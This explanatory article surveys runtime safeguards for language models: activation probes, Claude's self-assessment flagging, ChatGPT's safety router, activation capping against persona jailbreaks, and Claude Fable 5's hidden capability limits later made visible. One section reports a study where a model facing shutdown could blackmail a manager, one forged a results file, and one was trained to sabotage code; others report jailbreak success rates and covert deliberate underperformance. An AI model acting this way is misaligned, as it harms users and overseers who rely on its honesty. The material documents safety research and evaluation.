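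Combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than either did alone. The combined system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below one threshold and as harmful if it is above a second, higher one. It passes the prompts in between to Flash, which were about 8% of the total in one version. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a combination can have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and many of the differences could be due to chance. Google has since used the findings to add probes that detect cyberattacks to the public version of Gemini.

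### Asking Claude about the conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a detector it calls self-assessment, which had been running since June. After Claude replies, it receives a hidden instruction to assess the whole conversation, including that reply. Claude writes a short answer that can give the reason for a flag, the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The user does not see the answer, and a flag leads to further review instead of an immediate block.

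Self-assessment takes little computation because of the prefix cache. If a conversation is 5,000 tokens long, a separate classifier has to process all 5,000, even though Claude has just done so. With self-assessment, the server reuses Claude's stored computation for the conversation and adds the question at the end, so Claude only has to process the question and write its answer. This adds about ten tokens per check and less than 2% more computation, according to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

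Prothom Alo contrasts this with an increase of about 24% under Anthropic's earlier safeguards. That figure matches the first version of Constitutional Classifiers. The newer version, which starts with a probe, adds only about 1%. Self-assessment therefore adds much less overhead than a separate text classifier, but not much less than a probe.

The idea appeared in earlier work. Anthropic's 2025 study of low-compute monitors included a detector that added a classification prompt to the main model. McKenzie and colleagues also pointed out that Llama 3.3 70B could check conversations with less computation if the question came at the end, but they did not know how this would affect its accuracy.

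Self-assessment falls between a probe and a text classifier. Like a probe, it uses the internal state the model built up while reading the request and writing the reply. But a probe applies its own learned weights to that state, while Claude continues from it through all its layers and reports the result in words. An auditor can read the question and the answer, but they don't show how Claude reached that answer. An operator who cannot access activations could use the same method by adding a question to the end of each conversation. The housing charity could ask whether the last reply gave advice on a particular legal dispute, though it would have to measure how reliably its model answered.

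On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive prompted classifier had flagged. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%, and the false-positive rate was 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught 43% at the same false-positive rate, but the categories and labels are too different for a direct comparison. The stronger classifier's labels were also assumed to be correct, so a harmful conversation that Claude recognised and the classifier missed would count as a false positive.

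A false-positive rate of 1% is acceptable for later review but would be too high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones, of which self-assessment would flag about 78. It would also flag about 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A second check can filter out false flags before anyone takes action. Reviewing flags later also makes it easier to notice patterns across conversations. In August, according to Prothom Alo, self-assessment found more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse content linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities.

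### Disguised wording and unfamiliar inputs

The best-supported advantage of reusing a model's internal state is that it saves compute. The savings are large in all of these systems and follow directly from how the detectors work. The evidence that activations reveal a meaning hidden by the wording is much weaker.

In Kramár and colleagues' Gemini tests, the moving-window probe missed 2.4% of harmful requests that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7% and Pro 10.6%. When a language model rewrote each request to conceal its purpose, the probe missed 42.5%, Flash 20.7% and Pro 33.9%. If activations generally exposed disguised requests, the probe should have done better than Flash and Pro in both tests.

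Kramár and colleagues also cite Youstra and colleagues, who found that probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher. This is the most plausible case for reading activations instead of text, because a separate classifier may not be able to decode the cipher.

Activations also represent wording, and a probe can learn to depend on it. McKenzie and colleagues tested a probe on a question from someone who had carried a food delivery through emergency exit doors and wondered whether that was wrong. The probe classified the question as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" could lower the score even when the situation was serious. The probe had still learned much more than a list of words, since it far outperformed a word-frequency classifier on the test conversations.

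Unfamiliar inputs also test whether a probe has learned the meaning of a category. McKenzie and colleagues kept two of their six collections entirely out of development. On the collection of requests meant to provoke harmful replies, the probes beat every text reader except Llama 3.3 70B. On the collection of posts about mental health, the probes did worse than almost all the text readers, including most of the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. Labeling errors are probably not the cause, because human annotators agreed with the labels 92% of the time on this collection.

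Extra training can repair some of these failures. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved after training on just 32 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test data, and with more of them the probes outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers did not give the text classifiers this extra training. An operator can do the same by labelling a few dozen real conversations, but only after noticing that the detector works badly on them.

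A detector that answers a question in words may adapt to new kinds of harm more easily than a probe. Anthropic removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from self-assessment's training data, and Claude still caught 90% of such cases, Prothom Alo reports. Claude had presumably learned what fraud is from its general training, whereas someone building a probe has to choose a category in advance and collect examples of it. None of these detectors is dependable against people trying to mislead it, as McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues and Anthropic acknowledge.

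### What the model is about to do

A model may respond to the same question by refusing, answering honestly or making something up, and its activations might show which it will do before the text makes this clear. The systems described so far do not test this, because the probes classify the conversation they are given and self-assessment runs after Claude has replied.

Other research suggests that activations do contain such information. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of J-lens, a method that looks for internal concepts that influence what a model may say later, even if it never says it. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that a manager who planned to shut Claude down was having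 an affair. Claude never blackmailed him, but concepts such as "fake" were active before it began to reply. When the researchers suppressed those concepts, Claude sometimes blackmailed him.

The suppression shows that the concepts affected Claude's choice and did not just accompany it. In another case, a model asked to improve a system's performance forged the results file instead, and the concept "manipulation" was active while it did so. In a third model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, concepts such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active even during ordinary requests that would have given a reader no reason to suspect sabotage.

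These examples come from an investigation and do not establish how well a detector would work. An operator would need to know how often the same concepts appear when the model is about to behave normally, since a model helping with a crime novel might also have the "fraud" concept active. The operator would also need a comparison with a text classifier that reads the model's reasoning and the first part of its reply. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether there are dangerous states that only activations can reveal.

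Many operators mainly need to know what a user is asking for, so the question matters less to them. The housing charity, for example, wants to recognise requests about legal disputes, and these are usually clear from the tenant's message. Access to the model's plans would be more useful to an operator who worries about what the model itself might do, for instance when it can send emails or change files without waiting for approval.

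## ChatGPT's safety router and an activation-level alternative

Some of ChatGPT's models respond to people in distress better than others. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router that sends sensitive or emotional messages to one of these better models, even if the user has picked a different one. Activation capping, which researchers published in January 2026, addresses a related problem without switching models. It corrects a model's activations when the model departs from its usual character as a helpful assistant, which can happen in long emotional conversations.

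### What OpenAI has said about the router

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and ChatGPT already had a router that chose between them and fast chat models. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

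By the end of the month, testing had begun and the category had widened to "sensitive and emotional topics", according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025). The router decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. Suppose the housing charity's tenant is using GPT-4o, an older model, and writes that she can't sleep for fear of losing her flat. That message might go to GPT-5, and her next one, about descaling a kettle, might go back to GPT-4o. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked.

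On 3 October, to get help to users sooner, OpenAI switched the destination for sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, if the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant with advice from mental health experts, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, the model now performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these messages. The wording of the notes suggests that users who had chosen a reasoning model kept one.

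### Evidence about the model, but not the detector

The table shows results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The second column gives OpenAI's estimate of what share of ChatGPT messages show signs of each problem. The next two give the percentage of replies in difficult test conversations that software graded as meeting OpenAI's guidelines, before and after the retraining. For the last column, clinicians compared the retrained GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

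| Problem | Share of messages | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm or suicide | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The last column is the most relevant to routing because it compares a model that the router moved messages away from with the model it sent them to. It is reasonably good evidence that switching models helped when it happened, although OpenAI wrote the guidelines and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

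OpenAI has given no figure for how often the router switched models when it should have. If it rerouted 80% of messages about self-harm, and the ones it missed were otherwise similar, a GPT-4o user would have received about 42% fewer undesired replies (0.8 × 52%) instead of 52% fewer.

As with Anthropic's self-assessment, false triggers can easily outnumber correct ones in categories this rare. In a million messages, at most 900 would fall into the three groups, and a detector that fired on 0.5% of the rest would switch models by mistake nearly 5,000 times. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that finding enough of these conversations means accepting some false positives, which is defensible when the action is as mild as routing.

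### The complaints

Many paying users still disliked the router. They had chosen a model, often GPT-4o, and found that another one was answering. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the router off or easily see when it had acted. One complained of "silent overrides" and said the model picker had become theatre. OpenAI replied with Turley's statement, in which he explained the system's purpose and promised disclosure on request, but offered no setting to disable it.

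Telling users about a model switch only when they ask is weak disclosure, because they must first suspect that a switch happened. OpenAI could have addressed this complaint by visibly labeling each switch while keeping the routing. Users' objection to losing the model they chose is harder to address, because the router exists partly to protect people whose preferred model handles distress badly.

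Users also tried to work out the router's rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one user's tests, in which harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about the model's own persona or awareness, often went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". A second label, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to be linked to requests for something potentially illegal. OpenAI's statements do not confirm the labels or these triggers. If the tests are right, the harmless messages were false triggers under OpenAI's description of routing for acute distress, but some of them fit its description of routing for emotional topics.

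### What became of it

On 11 December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, and The Decoder reported that their distressed messages were no longer routed to reasoning models either. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on safety tests and said that these users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source blamed slow reasoning models for a fall in daily users. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

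Two months later, on 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although many complainants had wanted to keep it. It also retired the original GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, which had taken over from GPT-4o. This removed much of the reason for the router, because every user now had a model trained more recently for these conversations.

OpenAI's later work relies on that training and on better context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious risk. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% in test cases about suicide and self-harm that ran across several conversations. Using these summaries is closer to prompt switching than to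 routing, since the same model answers with extra text to guide it. It also addresses a weakness of judging messages one at a time, since an ordinary question can mean something different after what the user said last week.

The announcement does not mention the router, and neither do the October 2026 entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which record the arrival of GPT-6 models in ordinary chats. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to distress routing for paying users, so as of December 2026 it is unclear whether any of it still runs.

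### Rerouting in Codex

OpenAI documented a second use of routing more fully. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 because it was less capable in this area. Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5 also uses a model chosen for its limited abilities, unlike the distress router, which chose a model for its strengths.

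A false trigger was therefore worse for the user, and OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate security work or even work unrelated to security. A bug reportedly caused more mistaken flags soon after launch. Some checks applied to the whole account, so a user could lose access to the stronger model until they verified their identity through the Trusted Access programme. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

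Disclosure eventually became better than in ChatGPT. An early test version of the command-line program showed a notice when it rerouted a request, and OpenAI promised the same for its other programs within days. Developers could also see the responding model's name in their request logs.

OpenAI later gave users more control. For some GPT-5.6 models, a flagged request in Codex waits for an additional safety check, and the user sees a message explaining the delay. The answer then continues, or the user learns that Codex cannot show it. OpenAI may also offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and it promises not to use this check to switch models without telling the user. After many risky requests, the extra check can still apply temporarily to everything the user asks of the affected models, including questions unrelated to security.

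### What survives a change of model

When a conversation moves to another model, the new model receives the text but not the first model's activations. If the tenant has mentioned her landlord's name and the size of her deposit, the new model can use both, but anything the first model computed and did not put into words is lost.

The style of the replies can change more noticeably. GPT-4o users had already complained that GPT-5 was cold when it came out in August 2025, and OpenAI had adjusted its tone in response. A sudden change in tone just after someone has confided something painful could feel like a rebuke, even if the new reply is safer. Switching back is awkward too, because GPT-4o then continues from a careful reply it would not have written. In Codex, a weaker model may have to finish work that a stronger one planned.

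OpenAI's published tests evaluate the replies. They do not show whether distressed users kept talking after the router switched models, or whether they learned to avoid words that might trigger a switch. Both questions matter because the system is meant to help people while they are upset.

### How activation capping works

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to stop a model's behaviour from deteriorating without switching to another model. They worked in research programmes connected with Anthropic but used open models because they needed access to activations.

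They first had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under each of five system prompts. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model was fully in character, then took the mean across roles. They subtracted this mean from the model's average activation when it answered as itself. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, points from role-playing towards the ordinary assistant.

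An activation's position along this axis indicates how far the model has drifted. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual position in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about whether the model was conscious. Drift did not always lead to harm, but the further a model had drifted, the more often it then answered a harmful question.

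Activation capping limits the drift with this formula:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along v, so the cap is actually a floor. For example, in two dimensions, let v be (1,0) and τ be 2. The activation (3,4) has a position of 3, which is above the floor, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (0.5,4) has a position of 0.5, so capping adds 1.5 along v and moves it to (2,4).

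The formula uses the same direction to detect when an activation is below the floor and to correct it. Unlike Conditional Activation Steering, capping adds only enough to bring the activation up to the floor, so an activation just below it hardly changes. However, Lu and colleagues set the floor near the average position of the model's normal replies, so some ordinary replies will also change slightly.

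### What capping did in tests

Lu and colleagues found the axis in three models and reported capping results for two of them, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Changing one layer had too little effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token.

The test used 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, a large effect for a small change to the activations. But roughly 26% to 35% of attacks would still succeed, far more than an operator would want against a determined attacker.

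With the best settings, the models did about as well as before, and in some cases slightly better, on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose those settings by comparing results on the same jailbreaks and capability tests, so results on new prompts might be somewhat less favourable.

The evidence on distress consists of a few conversations. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, withdrew from other people and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama encouraged it. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, Llama still offered support but suggested contact with other people, and it recognised the later messages as signs of serious distress. Because the user's messages were fixed, the replay cannot show how a person would have responded to the better replies. Lu and colleagues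 do not claim that those replies were the best possible.

### Two different things to detect

The router detects distress in the user, while capping responds to a change in the model. These often occur together, but either can happen alone. If the tenant hints at suicide and the model misses the hint while staying in character, the cap does nothing. A router might detect the hint and send the message to a model better trained to handle it. Conversely, a jailbreak can push a model out of character without any sign of distress for a router to detect.

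Capping can trigger on harmless requests too. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice also moved models away from the assistant end of the axis, so a novelist who wants a convincing villain might get a blander one. None of the four capability tests measured creative writing. Distance from the assistant is also a crude measure of danger. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

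Capping has a clearer advantage in continuity. It keeps the same model, knowledge and stored computation, and should change the tone less than switching to a different model would. But it can only return a model to its normal behaviour. If GPT-4o's normal replies to a person in crisis were poor, capping would have preserved them, whereas OpenAI's clinicians found improvements when a retrained model answered.

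OpenAI used its router on live conversations but has not published the router's rates of misses and false triggers. Less is known about capping. Lu and colleagues report no deployment, describe production use as an open challenge, and did not test frontier models or reasoning. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text in Qwen3-32B did not transfer to other languages, where normal replies can occupy a different position on the axis. A charity whose tenants write in several languages would have to measure each language, or risk steering replies in some of them all the time.

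The two methods could also be combined. Lu and colleagues suggest using the position on the axis as a live warning of drift, and that warning could trigger a router. A detector for distressed users could also switch capping on only for them. This would leave the novelist's villain unchanged but remove the protection against persona jailbreaks, where the evidence for capping is strongest.

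## Claude Fable 5: hidden limits replaced by visible fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two different ways of handling risky requests. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because it is so good at hacking. To make Fable 5 safe for the public, Anthropic added detectors for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training one model on another's replies). When one of these detectors fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

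Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models, the most advanced ones, differently. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective and did not tell the user. It disclosed this on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The examples in the passage were pipelines for pretraining (the long first stage of learning from text), infrastructure for training on many machines at once, and the design of AI chips.

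Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also hold back developers who ignored the terms.

Researchers and developers began to protest within hours. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic announced late on 10 June that requests about frontier development would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and it revised the system card the next day. Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus later said the hidden limits had run for the first two days after launch, according to *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* on the Vietnamese news site Soha.

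### What the hidden limits may have been

In the original card, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5 through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". vLLM Semantic Router modifies prompts by inserting a new system prompt, and Conditional Activation Steering is based on steering vectors. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A server can apply the extra weights to only some requests, so a detector can trigger this method too.

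Anthropic has not said which of the three it used. The words "such as" and "or" leave open whether it used one, several or something else. The revised card describes the old safeguards only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits all three. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* assumes that Anthropic silently rewrote users' prompts, but the card does not confirm this. The episode is therefore not evidence that activation steering works or fails in a commercial product.

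It is also unclear what a weakened answer looked like. It could have been competent but unambitious code, or code with mistakes that Fable 5 would normally have avoided. Many users assumed the code had such mistakes. One Reddit user, quoted by Gizmodo, thought a refusal or an error message would be fair but described the hidden limits as "taking your money and poisoning your code base".

### How the visible fallback works

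The cybersecurity safeguard is a cascade modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++. An activation probe runs first, then a trained classifier, and their combined results determine whether Fable 5 is stopped from answering. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it expects the most widespread abuse to take that form.

What happens next depends on how the user reaches the model, according to the revised card.

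| Where the request comes from | Default action | How the switch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and phone apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice naming the model |
| Messages API, for developers' own programs | Block, with no answer | A refusal with a reason and a category |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the user cannot change this | An event in the record of the session |

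A developer who uses the API can write code that sends the blocked request to another model, or can ask Anthropic's server to do this automatically. If the housing charity built its assistant on Fable 5 and did neither, a tenant whose message the detector wrongly flagged would get no answer. In the Claude app, the same detector would flag the message, but Opus would answer it.

Fallback limits users to what the second model can do, and how much capability they lose depends on the task. In a test of writing working exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, both without safeguards, so fallback removes most of the capability. The loss would be much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a description, because Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%.

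### Cybersecurity tests of the detector

Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must build an attack using a known flaw in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The run covered 41 flaws, with five attempts at each in two versions of the test, for a total of 410 episodes. The safeguards flagged 407 of them (99.3%), though nobody tried to disguise that the tasks were about hacking.

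The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. A late flag is understandable, because the start of an attack can look like ordinary debugging. 10a Labs, one of the outside companies that tested the safeguards, found that they detected the wider pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. But by then the stronger model had already worked on the problem for a while, and Opus 4.8 would take over with those earlier turns in its context.

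Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and therefore does not publish separate scores. The conclusion is plausible, but the 407 flags don't prove it because they don't show how much of the difficult work fell in the first 27 turns. Anthropic's launch post gives more direct evidence from cybersecurity tests run with the fallback turned off, so that a flag stopped the model. Fable 5 made no progress on these tests.

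Disguised attacks are harder to stop. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could get through some steps of longer tasks but could not reliably complete a long one. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could start again whenever it was blocked, completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic does not regard the 5% as a sign of serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and could also have legitimate uses. The 5% apparently measures what an attacker can get from Fable 5 itself. In the apps, someone who sets off the detector is switched to Opus 4.8, where the rate was 57%.

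### What fallback did to a benchmark score

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task five times per model, for 445 trials each. The unrestricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 finished the task in those cases.

If these trials were typical, Fable 5's score would be a weighted average of the other two:

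score = (1 − f) · M + f · O

where f is the share of trials that fell back, M is the score of Mythos 5 and O that of Opus 4.8. This gives 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or about 86.9. The real score was 2.6 points lower. Fallback in a fifth of the trials cost Fable 5 about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

The most likely reason is that the trials that fell back were not typical. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower overall than Mythos 5, and if all of the loss came from the 20.9% of trials that fell back, the loss on those trials averaged 3.7/0.209, or 17.7 points. On Terminal-Bench as a whole, Opus 4.8 is only 5.3 points behind. It would have to be much further behind on the flagged tasks than on the rest, which is quite plausible because the safeguards look for security work and Mythos 5 is unusually strong at it. Difficulty alone would not explain the loss, because if the flagged tasks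 were equally hard for both models, switching between them would lower the score no more than usual.

The handover may also hurt performance. Opus 4.8 has to continue from another model's half-finished plan, perhaps one it can't carry out. The tasks also have time limits, so any time Opus 4.8 spends working out what has already happened leaves less for finishing the task. Anthropic could separate this effect from the choice of tasks by comparing the flagged trials with trials in which Opus 4.8 worked on the same tasks from the start, but the card contains no such comparison.

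Part of the gap could be luck. If we treat the 445 trials as independent, the difference between the predicted and actual scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.6 points in either direction more than one time in five. The actual uncertainty should be somewhat smaller because the models all attempted the same 89 tasks.

Fallback barely affects scores on tests less related to security. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. They tied at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. Anthropic didn't report a Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form. This task is harmless in this setting but falls within the blocked category of cybersecurity work.

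Outside testers could not do this arithmetic if the switches were hidden. They would see a score of 84.3% but could not tell whether the model was weaker than advertised, the test was noisy, or something had interfered with a fifth of the trials. Understanding AI reports that critics of the hidden limits raised this problem, fearing that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model.

### How many requests the safeguards affected

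Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is reassuring for most users but much less so for the affected organisations. If 0.1% of organisations were affected and every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of the traffic from those organisations. AI researchers probably send more than average, so the true share may well be lower, but someone who builds training systems for a living could still have met the limits every day.

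Anthropic's early figures showed the visible safeguards firing in under 5% of sessions at launch. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.03%. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch, though Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time Understanding AI published its article. Whether this counts as a false trigger is debatable, because Anthropic had decided to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 for the time being. The detector was arguably doing what Anthropic intended and the category was too wide, which a better detector would not have fixed. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the release but called the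 safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### Anthropic's reason for secrecy, and its critics

Anthropic apologised on 10 June, saying that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison reproduces its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to develop because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false triggers.

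A developer who wants help with a forbidden training pipeline and sees a notice each time the detector fires can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand that, the detector has to cover a wide margin around the forbidden category, including some harmless requests. If the developer never learns whether the detector fired, they can't use that feedback to adjust the request, and the margin can be smaller. Anthropic warned of such false positives when it made the safeguard visible, telling Goldman that users might see more of them while it refined the classifiers.

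But the argument is only about how many false triggers there are, and a hidden one does far more harm than a visible one. A researcher who sees that Opus 4.8 has answered can rephrase the question, use another company's model or complain. If she instead gets a weakened answer without knowing it, she may spend a week looking for a fault in her own work, and she can't report the error. Anthropic would then lose the complaints that help it improve a detector, and nobody outside the company could check whether false triggers were rare. The secrecy was also only partial, because the policy was public. A competitor could have put the same development questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and looked for places where the stronger model did suspiciously badly.

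In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected sharply to the secrecy. He called an AI model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a downgrade as it did for biology. He accepted Anthropic's right to impose visible limits, even frustrating ones. Anthropic made the change he asked for within two days. Lambert gave it credit for acting quickly but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

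Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, which would increase its power over them. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would also affect people who build AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic maintains that its classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Making the fallback visible doesn't settle this dispute, but it gives researchers a way to show that they have been affected. Willison welcomed the change but still thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

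### Guarantees about how a model is run

Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic tries to give the model in training, says that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and should not deceptively "sandbag" (underperform on purpose). Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden limits plausibly broke this commitment without any change to the training. Even if Claude was as honest as its training made it, the system around it could still give the user a deliberately poor answer.

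Forethought, a research organisation, is more concerned about other uses of the same machinery than about Fable 5. A company could make a generally impartial model favour one government whenever a classifier recognised a certain topic. It could apply the change to a single political party or person, and withdraw it within hours. This would be much easier to hide than a change to the training target. Once the capability existed, governments might also press companies to use it, as they have pressed social media companies to promote or suppress certain kinds of speech.

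It proposes a pledge and a "system spec". Under the pledge, a company would not use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who found a breach would have the same reason to speak out as if the company had violated its published rules for the model. The system spec would describe how the whole deployed system behaves, not only what the developer trained the model to do.

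A pledge against undisclosed interventions might not have stopped Anthropic, because Anthropic did disclose the policy. Forethought therefore adds that disclosure must be prominent, and a paragraph in a long system card would not qualify. This requirement does not settle whether a company must announce the general policy or each use of it. The public knew about the Fable 5 policy within hours, but users resented being unable to tell when it was affecting them.

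The pledge is hard to enforce because an outsider who sees a poor answer can't tell an intervention from an ordinary mistake, so it depends almost entirely on insiders. Forethought concedes that this protection is rather weak and wants third parties to verify such promises eventually. Its main argument still seems right, and it applies to every gated system described so far. Thorough testing of a model reveals little about what users will get if the operator can add a detector and an action afterwards.

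### Was the secrecy a result of the method?

Steering can be disclosed as easily as routing. The server adds a vector only after the detector fires, so it could display a notice at the same time. Routing can also be hidden, and many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's safety router switched models without telling them. Anthropic therefore chose to hide the Fable 5 limits, since steering, prompt changes and extra weights did not require it.

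The methods differ in how easy they are to hide. Another model usually has a different style, and its name may appear in a developer's logs unless the operator falsifies it. With steering or a changed prompt, the operator can truthfully say that Fable 5 wrote the answer, so an operator who wants secrecy has good reason to prefer these methods.

They also differ in how useful a notice is to the user. A user who learns that Opus 4.8 answered knows roughly what that means, because Opus 4.8 is a public model that anyone can try separately, and its test results are published. A user told that Fable 5 had answered with reduced ability would have to guess how much ability was missing and on which tasks. To make that notice equally useful, Anthropic would have to test the weakened version as a separate model and publish the results.

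Anthropic replaced its original method instead of keeping it and adding a notice. The change brought this safeguard into line with those for cybersecurity and biology. Once the user knows about the intervention, a weakened Fable 5 offers little that Opus 4.8 doesn't, and Opus 4.8 is a complete model that Anthropic has already tested.

### Reasoning failures and apparent distress

Weakening a capable model while it runs also had side effects. In a short passage of the system card on model welfare (whether a model has interests that deserve moral consideration), Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what looked like distress. The behaviour resembled "answer thrashing", a problem Anthropic had already documented in Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

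Anthropic then monitored apparent distress during development, using both outward signs and probes for distress in the model's activations. It reports that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without safeguards. It gives no numbers and does not say which method the faulty prototypes used.

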